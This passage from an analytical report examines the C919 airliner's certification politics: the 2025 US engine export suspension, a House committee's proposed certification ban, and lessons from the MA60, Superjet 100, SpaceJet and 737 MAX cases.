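### The American engine suspension of 2025

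The C919 now flies with only one type of engine, CFM's LEAP-1C. GE supplies the hot section, according to Caixin Global's *US Export Curbs Threaten China's Homegrown Jet Ambitions* (2025). This section, where fuel burns and the hottest gas drives the turbine, is among the hardest parts of a jet engine to make. Because the section is American, the US government can stop the whole engine from reaching COMAC, even though France's Safran owns half of CFM.

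On 28 May 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department had suspended some of the licences that let American companies sell products and technology for the C919. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025), the newspaper cited one person for the suspension and two who said it was a response to China's restrictions on critical mineral exports. The Commerce Department told Reuters only that it was reviewing strategic exports to China and had suspended licences "in some cases". Flying's *U.S. Blocks Sale of CFM Aircraft Engine to China* treated this statement as largely confirming the story.

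The trade publication The Air Current independently confirmed that LEAP-1C exports had stopped, and found that the United States had also stopped approving exports of the C909's engine. COMAC could keep building only until it ran out of the engines already in China. The American suppliers GE, Honeywell and RTX declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "abusing export controls" and of stretching the idea of national security too far, Reuters reported.

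The suspension lasted about five weeks. On 3 July, the US government told GE that it could resume shipments, as part of a deal in which China would again deliver rare-earth magnets, according to one unnamed person cited in Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025). The United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software the same week. GE later confirmed that it could ship engines again, according to FlightGlobal's *USA lifts prohibition of GE Aerospace and CFM engines to China*.

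The suspension and its end are therefore well documented. The evidence for a bargain over minerals comes more from unnamed sources, but the sequence of events fits it closely. ch-aviation's *US to lift restrictions on engine exports to COMAC* also describes the embargo as retaliation for the rare-earth controls.

The lost weeks explain only a small part of COMAC's poor year. At its target rate of 75 aircraft a year, COMAC would have built about seven in 36 days, and it missed the target by about 60. The suspension may have disrupted its planning for longer. But finished C919s were still waiting for engines and other parts in April 2026, nine months after exports resumed, according to a South China Morning Post report that ITIF cites.

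The US Commerce Department stopped a shipment through export licensing, which controls where technology may go. The FAA had no part in the decision, and nobody in the American government suggested that the engine or the aircraft was unsafe. The episode therefore gives airlines little reason to doubt the FAA's safety findings, but it does give them a reason to hesitate to order the C919, since another dispute could delay their aircraft.

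### Why China's own engine is not a quick way out

China has been developing its own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, since 2011. The state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China leads the work. As far as Western analysts knew, the engine had not yet flown on a C919. Even if the CAAC certifies it by 2028, ITIF does not expect mass production before 2030 or extensive service before the mid-2030s.

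A new engine needs two sets of approvals, the first of which is its own type certificate. To get it, the manufacturer has to run the engine for long periods at high power, fire birds into it, and release a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing will contain the pieces. Passing these tests shows that the engine is sound by itself.

The regulator then has to approve the aircraft with that engine fitted. If one engine fails during take-off, for example, the other pushes the nose to one side, and the pilot has to hold the aircraft straight with the rudder. The minimum speed at which the rudder can do this depends on the remaining engine's thrust, so COMAC would have to measure it again and might have to change the take-off figures that pilots use. The new engine's computer also has to work with the C919's flight-control computers, including when one of them sends a wrong signal. The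 regulator would need new evidence on fuel use, noise and fire protection too.

Foreign regulators would have the same work to do. The LEAP-1C already has American and European certificates, but the CJ-1000A has neither. EASA would have to learn how a new Chinese company designs engines while still learning how COMAC designs airliners.

COMAC could sell two versions, one with the Chinese engine for airlines at home and one with the LEAP for export. Most of its orders are Chinese, so this would protect most of its business from American export controls. But the United States could still stop the export version, which is the one foreign regulators could approve most easily.

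ITIF wants the United States to use this power again. It argues that engines give the United States even more leverage over China than chip-making equipment does, and that Western governments could set China's airliner plans back by a decade. It also argues that GE would lose little, because engines are scarce worldwide and other customers would buy them.

Aboulafia, the consultant who testified on COMAC in February 2025, agrees that China is far from independent in engines. But he warned that shutting China out of supply chains could speed up its push for self-sufficiency, according to The Star's *US can keep edge over China aviation by staying integrated with it* (2025).

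A long embargo could plausibly hurt COMAC badly until about 2030 and, in the longer term, push China to finish the CJ-1000A. The 2025 embargo is a bigger problem for ITIF's argument, because China had minerals that American industry needed and the embargo ended within weeks. The United States would have to expect the same response to a second embargo.

### The House committee's recommendation

The House Select Committee on China published *China's Wingmen* on 19 November 2026, after a year-long investigation. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had already linked aviation to the minerals dispute in September 2025, when he urged the Trump administration to restrict or suspend Chinese airlines' landing rights unless China restored full access to rare earths, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker wants Trump to restrict Chinese flights over rare earths access* (2025).

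The new report from the Select Committee on the CCP focuses mainly on military risk. The committee argues that anything Western suppliers teach COMAC could reach the Chinese air force, because under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. It found that Honeywell, GE Aerospace and Collins had repeatedly obtained licences for technology transfers involving military users or companies linked to them. The committee itself describes the commercial arrangements as lawful, and the companies told Reuters that they had complied with export law.

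The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) had made a similar case about Safran in a March letter to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. It objected to Safran's joint ventures in China, including one with COMAC's manufacturing arm in Shanghai. It pointed out that the US Treasury had listed AVIC, a COMAC shareholder, as a Chinese military-industrial company in 2021.

This is a serious argument for limiting what Western companies sell to COMAC, but a weaker one for withholding certification, because an American airline that bought a C919 would not be sending engine technology to China. But export sales would bring COMAC money, and an FAA review would teach its engineers something about American methods.

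The committee's second reason is that China subsidises COMAC and AVIC. The subsidies may well be unfair to Boeing, but an engineer can't use them to judge whether the wing is strong enough. Governments normally deal with subsidies through tariffs and trade cases.

Only the third reason, China's failure to publish its report on flight 5735, is directly relevant to the FAA's job, because it raises doubts about whether the CAAC would report defects. But the FAA could ask for service records before approving an aircraft, so the missing report does not justify refusing every Chinese aircraft regardless of the evidence that it is safe.

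The request that the FAA not certify "aircraft manufactured in China" is also broader than the committee probably intended. Read literally, it could cover the Airbus A320 family, a European design that the FAA approved long ago. Airbus had delivered 800 of these jets from its Chinese assembly line by December 2025. Most of them go to Chinese airlines, so the practical effect would be small, but an actual rule would need to specify whether it covered aircraft designed in China or aircraft assembled there.

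The committee's recommendations are not law, and the FAA does not have to follow them. Ryan (2026), in *House Panel Calls for Ban on FAA Certification of Chinese Aircraft*, reported that they had not become FAA rules. American law directs the FAA to issue a type certificate when a design meets its standards, so COMAC could probably challenge in court a refusal based only on subsidies, though Congress could change that law. The ban would have little effect for now, because COMAC has apparently not applied for an American certificate for the C919.

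The committee also warns that its own approach has a weakness. If the United States acts alone, companies in allied countries will take over much of the business, and China will keep getting Western technology while American suppliers lose sales. This warning applies more to some parts than to others. A European company might replace an American supplier of cabin or electronic equipment fairly soon, but it could not quickly replace the LEAP-1C, because any new engine would need the approvals described above.

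To put pressure on allies, the committee wants the US government to withdraw contracts from defence suppliers, including Airbus, that keep investing in China's aerospace industry, according to *US-Ausschuss will in China gebaute Flugzeuge die Zulassung verweigern*. China Money Network's *House China Committee Urges U.S. to Block Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (2026) reports that the committee also wants officials to reject, by default, French companies' bids for American aerospace firms until the bidders cut their ties to China's military-civil network. Airbus could therefore face pressure from both countries, with China holding up its deliveries over a certificate that Airbus does not control and American politicians threatening its contracts because it does business in China.

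China's embassy said the country opposed attempts to "politicize trade and tech issues". In the Global Times article *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification* (Chu, 2026), the magazine editor Wang Ya'nan called the proposals discriminatory and contrary to American law. He added that China was "fully capable" of reciprocal measures.

The Airbus hold makes that threat credible. According to ITIF, President Trump announced in May 2026 that China would buy at least 200 Boeing aircraft, and the CAAC could delay those deliveries in the same way. The CAAC's complaint about politicised approvals would be more persuasive if it had publicly explained the Airbus delay.

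### An allied refusal to buy

ITIF proposes that the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea agree that their airlines will not buy Chinese airliners. Its reasons are subsidies and the theft of Western technology, and it does not argue that the C919 is dangerous. It cites a 2018 American indictment that charged ten people with conspiring to steal aerospace secrets from 13 Western companies. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike concluded that such hacking had saved COMAC several years of development.

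Such an agreement would address the committee's worry about allies taking each other's business, but it would be hard to maintain. ITIF quotes Ryanair's head, Michael O'Leary, saying that his airline would order the C919 if it were 10 or 20 percent cheaper than an Airbus. The same paper includes an estimate that the C919 costs $90 million to $100 million, which is 10 to 19 percent less than the A320neo. Each government would have to stop its own airlines from making a saving of that size. Europe would also have to expect China to retaliate against Airbus, which had 55 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, by Tang's figures.

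The agreement would also leave out the countries where COMAC is selling aircraft. Laos and Cambodia have no manufacturer like Boeing or Airbus to protect, and Vietnam has only recently opened its market to Chinese aircraft.

Still, a purchase ban has one advantage over the House committee's recommendation. Governments can say openly that they are protecting their industry, and EASA can go on reviewing the aircraft and publish what it finds. A COMAC customer in Malaysia would then know that European airlines were staying away for reasons of trade, and could still use EASA's technical judgement. (A ban would also change what COMAC gains by meeting foreign requirements, which is a separate problem.)

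### Why the reason for a refusal matters

When a regulator refuses an aircraft because it is unsafe, it can name the requirement that the design fails. The manufacturer can then fix the fault and apply again, and other countries can check their own aircraft for the same fault. No fix will help if the regulator refused the aircraft because it is a rival's product. Other countries learn nothing about the aircraft from such a refusal, and they will find it harder to interpret the regulator's next decision.

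A made-up example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose one in ten new designs has a serious flaw, and a careful regulator refuses 95 percent of the flawed designs and 5 percent of the sound ones. The table compares this regulator with two that let politics influence their decisions.

| How the regulator behaves | Chance that a refused design is flawed | Chance that an approved design is flawed |
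|---|---|---|
| Judges only the evidence | 68% | 0.6% |
| Refuses half of the sound designs for political reasons | 17% | 1.1% |
| Approves half of the flawed designs under pressure | 53% | 5.5% |

A refusal by the careful regulator is a strong warning. If the regulator also rejects half of the sound designs, most of the aircraft it refuses are fine, and a small country that wants a cheap airliner could reasonably ignore the refusal. This becomes dangerous when the regulator finds a real defect. If the FAA adopted the committee's ban and its engineers later discovered that the C919's stall protection could push the nose down at the wrong moment, the airlines that most needed the warning might mistake it for another move in the trade dispute.

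Giving in to pressure does more harm to approvals. In the example, an approved design becomes about nine times as likely to have a serious flaw, and passengers cannot tell which approved aircraft have one. EASA therefore has more to lose by certifying the C919 early to free some Airbus jets than by taking another year over it.

China never claimed that the Airbus aircraft were unsafe, so the hold was less misleading than a false safety finding would have been. But it still damaged confidence in the CAAC, because foreign regulators now have some reason to think that Chinese officials will delay a safety approval when their government wants something. They may also wonder whether those officials would delay a safety warning.

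Such warnings also matter outside China. The LEAP-1C is closely related to the engines on the A320neo and the 737 MAX, so if mechanics in Shanghai find a crack, similar cracks could be present in aircraft in Chicago or Paris. GE and Safran would need the Chinese data within days, and Chinese airlines would need to trust the resulting inspection orders from the United States and Europe.

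## What happened to other aircraft that relied on their home regulator?

Four earlier airliners come close to the C919's position in some respect, but none matches it exactly. China exported the Xi'an MA60 on the CAAC's approval. Russia's Sukhoi Superjet 100 won the kind of European certificate COMAC wants. Japan's Mitsubishi sought American approval for its SpaceJet but gave up before getting it. The Boeing 737 MAX had both American and European approval, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

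| Aircraft | First approval | Who checked again | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA60 | CAAC, 2000 | Importing countries, to varying depth | 57 exported by 2016, fewer than half of them still flying |
| Superjet 100 | Interstate Aviation Committee, 2011 | EASA, 2012 | Few foreign sales; EASA suspended the certificate in 2022 |
| SpaceJet | Japan's regulator, never completed | FAA, never completed | Mitsubishi cancelled it in 2023 |
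| 737 MAX | FAA, 2017 | EASA and others, relying largely on the FAA | 346 deaths and a worldwide grounding |

### The MA60, exported on Chinese approval

The MA60 is a 60-seat turboprop that Xi'an Aircraft, part of the state-owned group AVIC, developed from a Chinese version of the Soviet Antonov An-24. In 1995 the FAA agreed to evaluate how the CAAC was certifying one of the MA60's predecessors, as a step towards possible American approval. The evaluation ended in mid-1996, when the applicant dropped the certification programme because of "design deficiencies", according to a 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation copied into the forum thread *COMAC C919*. Xi'an later turned that predecessor into the MA60 and began delivering it to Chinese airlines in 2000.

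Wuhan Airlines and other Chinese customers stopped flying the MA60 and cancelled orders after a crew forgot to lower the wheels in 2002 and landed one on its belly. One of these customers complained of poor performance and profitability. Aboulafia testified in 2025 that the MA60 is much heavier per seat than its closest competitor.

Xi'an had more success abroad for a while, exporting 57 aircraft by January 2016. The Journal found that at least 26 of those had gone into storage because of safety concerns, maintenance problems or other performance issues. Another six, or 11 percent of the exports, had been damaged beyond repair. The European ATR 72, a comparable aircraft, lost 3 percent of 835 that way over 26 years.

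The real gap is probably wider, because the ATRs had been flying for longer. If the exported MA60s had flown for six years on average and the ATRs for ten, the MA60 would have lost about 1.8 aircraft per 100 aircraft-years of service, compared with 0.3 for the ATR. With only six losses, luck could account for some of the difference, but even the low end of the plausible range for the MA60's rate, about 0.6, is twice the ATR's.

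The fatal crash was mostly the fault of the crew and their training. On 7 May 2011, an MA60 of the Indonesian airline Merpati Nusantara hit the sea near Kaimana, killing all 25 people on board. The pilots needed 5 kilometres of visibility but had only 2. They descended to 250 feet before abandoning the approach, then left the engines in their cruise setting and raised the flaps too early. The captain had 199 hours on the MA60 and nearly 7,000 on the Fokker 100, and had asked for a flap setting that only the Fokker has. These details come from *MA60, vicinity Kaimana West Papua Indonesia, 2011*, the safety website SKYbrary's summary of the official report. FlightGlobal also reported that investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to follow procedures.

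Merpati's next serious accident had more to do with the aircraft. Turboprop pilots slow down on the runway by setting the propellers to a high-drag angle. In the air, the same setting makes the aircraft drop. The MA60 has a lock that should keep pilots from selecting this setting until the wheels touch the ground, but on Merpati's aircraft the lock sometimes failed to open after landing. In April 2012 the airline changed its checklist so that pilots would open the lock by hand on every approach, without a risk assessment or the regulator's approval (Lacagnina, 2014, *Six-G Arrival*).

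On 10 June 2013, a trainee with 311 flying hours moved both power levers into the ground range about 100 feet above the runway at Kupang. The aircraft hit the runway at about six times the force of gravity, seriously injuring five of the 50 people on board. The airline had created the danger, but only to work around an unreliable part.

Investigators also found that the MA60's minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order at departure, allowed flights with the lock inoperative and open. Indonesian rules require a design in which no single failure, or likely combination of failures, can put the propellers into the ground range in flight. According to *MA60, Kupang Indonesia, 2013*, SKYbrary's summary, the investigators asked the Indonesian regulator to review the list. They also repeated earlier advice about flight recorders that did not meet the regulator's requirements.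 After Kaimana, they had told the regulator to inspect an aircraft's manuals and documents before issuing the aircraft's first certificate of airworthiness. Indonesia seems to have accepted the MA60 without comparing it closely enough with its own rules.

On the day of the Kupang accident, another MA60 ran off a runway in Myanmar. Myanmar's investigators concluded that the brakes and steering had failed after a loss of hydraulic pressure. The country had already had a similar accident and grounded its fleet that month, according to AFP's *NZ suspends Tonga aid over Chinese plane fears* (2013). The following February, the nose wheel of a Joy Air MA60 retracted as the aircraft rolled down the runway after landing at Zhengzhou.

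The CAAC quickly ordered airlines to inspect the landing gear of every MA60 with more than 6,400 take-offs, which grounded 15 aircraft in China, the Philippines, Laos, Zimbabwe and Bolivia, according to AIN's *MA-60s Grounded Following Landing Gear Failures* (2014). Xi'an also asked the CAAC to suspend all 60 aircraft in service so it could overhaul the gear. AIN counted 16 accidents involving the MA60 since 2009.

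The CAAC's order on the MA60 is the best evidence that the regulator will publicly require action on a defect in a Chinese airliner. The order came within about a month of the Zhengzhou accident and reached foreign operators. But the MA60 never had the C919's political importance, so a defect in it was less embarrassing.

The MA60 is useful mainly as evidence about the countries that buy Chinese aircraft, several of which accepted it and discovered its problems in service. It is a poor guide to the C919's design, because a different company developed the MA60 from a much older aircraft and many of its foreign operators were small airlines flying to difficult airports.

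### Tonga's gift from China

In 2013 China gave Tonga an MA60 for its domestic routes. Tonga's prime minister signed a type certificate for the aircraft on 20 February, and it first flew there on 6 July. New Zealand responded by suspending NZ$10.5 million in tourism aid, according to Matangi Tonga's *NZ suspends tourism aid to Tonga over MA60 safety concerns* (2013). New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, said the money would stay on hold until Tonga had certified the aircraft "to a high standard". In August New Zealand also warned its citizens against flying in it, according to UPI's *New Zealand warns of flying in Chinese-made MA60 aircraft* (2013).

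Tonga had a good legal case. It was the State of Registry, the MA60 would fly only inside Tonga, and Tonga's rules followed the same ICAO standards as New Zealand's. Its government promised not to carry passengers until the aircraft met those standards. New Zealand had no right to veto the Tongan certificate, but it controlled the aid, and Tonga's tourist businesses depended on New Zealand visitors.

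The pressure worked. RNZ's *Tonga dumps MA60* reported that the airline, Real Tonga, had bought two small Jetstream 32s and would stop flying the Chinese aircraft. By then, according to the head of Tonga's tourism authority, the travel warning had badly hurt businesses in the Vava'u islands.

Some Pacific media suspected a commercial motive. The subsidised MA60 service had driven out Chathams Pacific, a New Zealand-owned airline, according to ch-aviation's *New Zealand cuts aid after Real Tonga gets its first MA60*. That may have made ministers in Wellington more willing to act, but the safety concern had a basis, since two MA60s had crashed on the same day a month earlier. McCully could have settled the matter by naming a requirement that the aircraft failed, but he did not, so Tonga had no clear way to satisfy him.

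### The Superjet, approved in Europe but hard to sell there

Sukhoi designed the Superjet 100, a regional jet with about 100 seats, with exports in mind. Its engine came from a joint venture between France's Safran and Russia's Saturn. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which then certified aircraft for Russia and several other former Soviet states, approved the design in early 2011. EASA approved it about a year later, in February 2012. COMAC has been waiting for EASA's approval for about four years since the C919 was certified in China.

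The Superjet's European certificate brought in only a few foreign customers, and most of the more than 200 aircraft went to Russian operators. Mexico's Interjet took 22 and Ireland's CityJet took seven. Interjet struggled to get spare parts and engine repairs, parked much of its fleet and stripped some aircraft to keep others flying. CityJet gave up the Superjet in 2019. EASA had checked that the design was safe and that Sukhoi could deal with defects, but this did not ensure that airlines could get spare parts quickly.

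In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, EASA suspended the certificates of the Superjet and other Russian aircraft because of European sanctions, not a newly discovered fault. No EU airline was flying the Superjet by then, so the suspension itself changed little. Losing Safran's engine support hurt Russian airlines far more, and Russia has been developing a version with Russian engines and systems.

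A European certificate would therefore not protect COMAC from a serious political break with Europe. It could still help sales, since Interjet and CityJet would probably not have taken the Superjet without one. The Superjet's sales failed mainly because of poor support, and a C919 with an EASA certificate could have the same problem.

### The SpaceJet, which never received a certificate

Mitsubishi launched its regional jet in 2008 and planned to deliver the first in 2013. Japan had not produced an airliner since the YS-11 of the 1960s, so the manufacturer had to relearn how to build one and the Japanese regulator how to certify it. Mitsubishi also needed the FAA's approval, because most of its potential customers were American and it was unlikely to sell enough aircraft in Japan to continue without them.

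The design changed repeatedly. In 2009 Mitsubishi replaced the planned composite wing with an aluminium one. The jet first flew in November 2015, two years after the original delivery date. In January 2017 the company announced that it would have to move electronic equipment and redesign the wiring because systems meant to back each other up were too close together. A single event, such as a water leak or a small explosion, could disable several at once. A system safety assessment should find hidden common causes of failure like this one early. Correcting it in a finished aircraft delayed deliveries by about two years.

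Mitsubishi paused most of the work in 2020 and cancelled the programme in February 2023, after six delays and about 1 trillion yen (roughly $7.6 billion) in spending. Its test aircraft had flown more than 3,900 hours, but the design had neither a Japanese nor an American certificate.

Certification was a large part of the SpaceJet's trouble, but the jet also had market problems. American airlines' contracts with their pilots limit the weight of the jets that regional partners may fly for them, and the 90-seat version was too heavy. The pandemic then wiped out demand. Even with a certificate in 2020, Mitsubishi might have lost money on production as well as development.

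Unlike Mitsubishi, COMAC could certify its aircraft at home, deliver it to state airlines and seek foreign approval later. That saved the C919 programme from a similar end. But while Mitsubishi's fault never endangered a passenger, COMAC's route meant that any fault of this kind would go into service unless COMAC or the CAAC found it.

### How MCAS became dangerous

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with the A320neo. It applied to amend the 737's 1967 certificate instead of seeking a new one. The manufacturer of a changed aircraft has to show that the new parts, and whatever they affect, meet current requirements, but it can often leave the rest under older rules. This let Boeing keep the 737's simple warning lights, for example, instead of fitting a modern central alerting system.

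The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, chaired the panel, whose 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, including the CAAC. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the process for certifying modified aircraft had worked for individual changes but not for their combined effects. This mattered most for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

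MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Without it, the MAX might not have met the requirements for how the controls feel as the wing approaches a stall. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft's stall behaviour there had proved unacceptable. MCAS used a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

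Boeing's safety analysis did not treat this as a potentially catastrophic failure. According to the Indonesian accident report, Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS movement in the normal range of flight as only "major", which allowed a less rigorous analysis. It used the more serious grade, "hazardous", for a less common part of the flight range. A hazardous failure should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing factored in a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the range, so the system could fail about once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The panel wrote that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

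Boeing also relied on pilots to step in, assuming that they would recognise the problem within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome, but about 2.2 degrees in eight. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected a failure.

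### Who was checking Boeing's work

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people in industry. Boeing employees, supervised by a dedicated FAA office, made many of the findings that the MAX complied with the rules. Most aviation regulators delegate similarly because manufacturers employ far more specialists. The panel found that the FAA had not supervised Boeing closely enough, but it did not object to delegation itself.

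The FAA office may have had too few engineers, and some had limited knowledge of important technical subjects. Boeing employees doing the FAA's work reportedly faced "undue pressures". Separate FAA groups received information about MCAS in fragments, and the certification documents were not kept up to date as Boeing made the software more powerful. The panel believed that FAA engineers who understood the details would probably have demanded an issue paper. Writing one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

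Jacobsen (2024), then an FAA engineer, says in *Jacobsen Testimony* that he would have handled such a paper but didn't know about MCAS until after the first crash. He was shocked to learn that Boeing had designed it to use one sensor. He later found an explanation in Boeing's minutes of a June 2013 meeting, where staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA specialists who decided on training did not fully understand it either.

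*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) presents the findings of the committee's Democratic staff, who blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA was more independent of Boeing than the CAAC is of COMAC, but it still failed to check the most dangerous new feature of its country's most important airliner because it relied on Boeing to identify what needed checking.

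### Why EASA missed the fault too

EASA approved the MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. Under the agreement between them, EASA concentrated on the new features Boeing and the FAA had pointed out, differences between European and American rules, and a few subjects of its own. It looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. But nobody had adequately presented MCAS to EASA as either new or critical, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

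A made-up example shows how much this weakens a second review. Suppose the first regulator misses five of every 100 serious flaws, and the second misses 5 percent of the flaws it has a chance to find. If the second chooses freely where to look, about one flaw in 400 gets past both. If it looks only at subjects the first marked as important, and four of the five missed flaws lie elsewhere, about four in 100 get past both.

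Better information would not have solved everything, because EASA also missed problems in subjects it had chosen to study, presumably by not studying them deeply enough. Its original review had examined the wiring rules and the handling of false airspeed readings. When EASA went back after the crashes, it found that damage to one bundle of wires could make the stabiliser move by itself, which the wiring rules should have prevented, and that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do.

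Before the MAX crashes, the FAA and EASA were moving towards relying more on each other. In September 2017, six months after both had approved the MAX, they revised their procedures so that each could accept more of the other's approvals with no technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017).

### Two crashes and four days in March

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors had given false readings. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to stop unwanted movements of the stabiliser. EASA adopted the directive the same day, but neither regulator grounded the 737 MAX.

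An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The aircraft's left sensor had shown 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the emergency procedure required, but then could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser has already moved.

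The CAAC ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March. That day the FAA told other countries only that it was reviewing Boeing's planned changes. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March, and Canada and the United States followed on 13 March.

The CAAC rightly grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. It was not protecting a national manufacturer, and China had nothing to lose from embarrassing Boeing, but the order also grounded Chinese airlines' own aircraft, and other regulators soon reached the same conclusion. The early grounding doesn't show that the CAAC understood the aircraft any better, since it had also approved the MAX without discovering the fault. Europe cleared the MAX to return in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, when relations with Washington were poor. It is hard to see a technical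 reason for the extra two years.

### How EASA changed its reliance on the FAA

EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that other authorities would probably want a "second opinion" after the FAA cleared the MAX. "It was not like this a year ago," he added, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). EASA insisted on certifying all of Boeing's design changes itself and demanded a broader review of safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft and had reviewed more than 500 documents and actions by the time Ky spoke.

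This review found more than the MCAS fault. EASA's pilots got simulator results that differed from Boeing's documents. The hazard assessments of six systems were so weak that EASA questioned whether Boeing had followed normal practice, although it found no immediate danger in them. EASA banned the MAX from some precise satellite-guided approaches because Boeing had not tested those approaches with faulty sensors. It also obtained a commitment to improve the angle sensing system, first on the 737-10 and then on aircraft already flying. Some of these demands went beyond the urgent safety issues the FAA had concentrated on, according to Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*.

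Ky told the Parliament that such a failure would not happen in Europe because his agency, EASA, checked everything safety-critical. That assurance is limited, since MCAS had escaped attention because Boeing had not graded it as critical. Ky also said that his staff of 800 could not go through every manufacturer's software analysis. EASA still has to decide which parts of an aircraft to trust, but it now makes more of those choices itself.

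The FAA and EASA kept their agreement. They adopted a new version of their procedures in 2023 and amended it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. Under these procedures, EASA's list of subjects for special attention applies to American aircraft. EASA also took a more independent position on Boeing's larger 777X, which Ky discussed with Flottau and Broderick in *Ky*.

Closer checking has taken time. The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the 737-7, in August 2026 after nearly a decade of review. Aerospace Testing International reported that Boeing had to revise the flight-control software and crew alerts, and redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. United and WestJet had switched their orders to a larger version before the 737-7 was certified. In June, EASA and the FAA were still aligning their criteria for the 737-7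 and 737-10, according to Aviación al Día's *Boeing 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 certification enters final stretch* (2026). Customers have still stayed with the MAX family, whose order book stood at more than 7,200 aircraft in August.

### What this means for the C919

The Boeing 737 MAX weakens a common argument for Western approval, that the FAA and EASA would have caught whatever the CAAC missed. Both missed a fatal fault in the MAX, even though Boeing is one of the world's most experienced manufacturers. A Chinese official could fairly argue that their approval doesn't prove an aircraft is safe.

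In its original review of the MAX, EASA trusted the FAA, so it looked mainly where the American side directed it. It has no such history with the CAAC on large jets and therefore has reason to look for itself. This may make its review of the C919 more valuable than its original review of the MAX was. That benefit would disappear if EASA accepted the CAAC's view of which systems are critical before testing the CAAC's judgement.

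The South-East Asian countries that have accepted the C909 are closer to Indonesia's position with the MA60, because they rely heavily on the CAAC's work. They could ask for the list of failures that COMAC decided were not catastrophic, with its reason for each, which would take less work than a full review. Such a list for the 737 MAX would have included MCAS.

The American and Chinese cases also differ in how much was disclosed afterward. Outsiders know how the FAA went wrong because Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators published reports, Congress obtained Boeing's internal documents, and the FAA let foreign regulators, including China's, examine its work. China has not yet published a final report on flight 5735. If a design fault caused a C919 to crash, other countries would need a Chinese inquiry as open as the American one to know whether their own aircraft had the same fault.

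## Does the need for foreign approval keep safety requirements from eroding?

EASA found several more problems in the 737 MAX when it examined the aircraft more widely. The prospect of a strict foreign examination can also improve safety beforehand, because it gives the manufacturer a reason to build a safer aircraft and its government a reason not to relax the rules.

Without the need for foreign approval, safety checks may weaken because companies or countries that check less gain time, money or market share. This process is called competitive erosion of assurance here. Suppose a regulator lets its manufacturer skip a year of software review. The aircraft reaches airlines a year earlier and wins orders that would have gone to a rival that did the review. The rival then asks its own government for permission to skip the review too. Ministers may agree even if they think the review is sensible,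 because they can see the lost orders more easily than the accident the review might prevent.

If both manufacturers have to meet the same requirements in every market they care about, a company no longer benefits from skipping a review, because it can't sell abroad until it has done the work. This argument for uniform requirements holds even if neither government is especially conscientious. The obvious objection is that a country with enough customers of its own can do without foreign approval, and few countries buy more airliners than China.

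### When strict rules spread

Critics of globalisation have long warned of a "race to the bottom", in which countries relax their rules to attract business. The political scientist David Vogel argued in the 1990s that trade can also make rules stricter. His main example was California, which has led the United States on car emission standards since the early 1970s. Carmakers had to meet those standards to sell in a very large market, and building one kind of car was often cheaper than building two. Vogel called this the California effect.

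The evidence for Vogel's idea is mixed. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to ten essays on the subject, reports both lasting differences between countries and movement towards stricter standards. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets tend to have stricter emission standards. This fits the idea, although a government that wants a modern car industry might pursue both exports and cleaner cars.

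Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. They found "at best a minor role for California". The two results are compatible if the effect works mainly through products. California can refuse a car that pollutes too much, but it rarely refuses a product because the factory that made it pollutes. A foreign regulator can likewise refuse an airliner. It can even do so because of how the software was written, since it can ask for the development records and reject the aircraft if they are poor.

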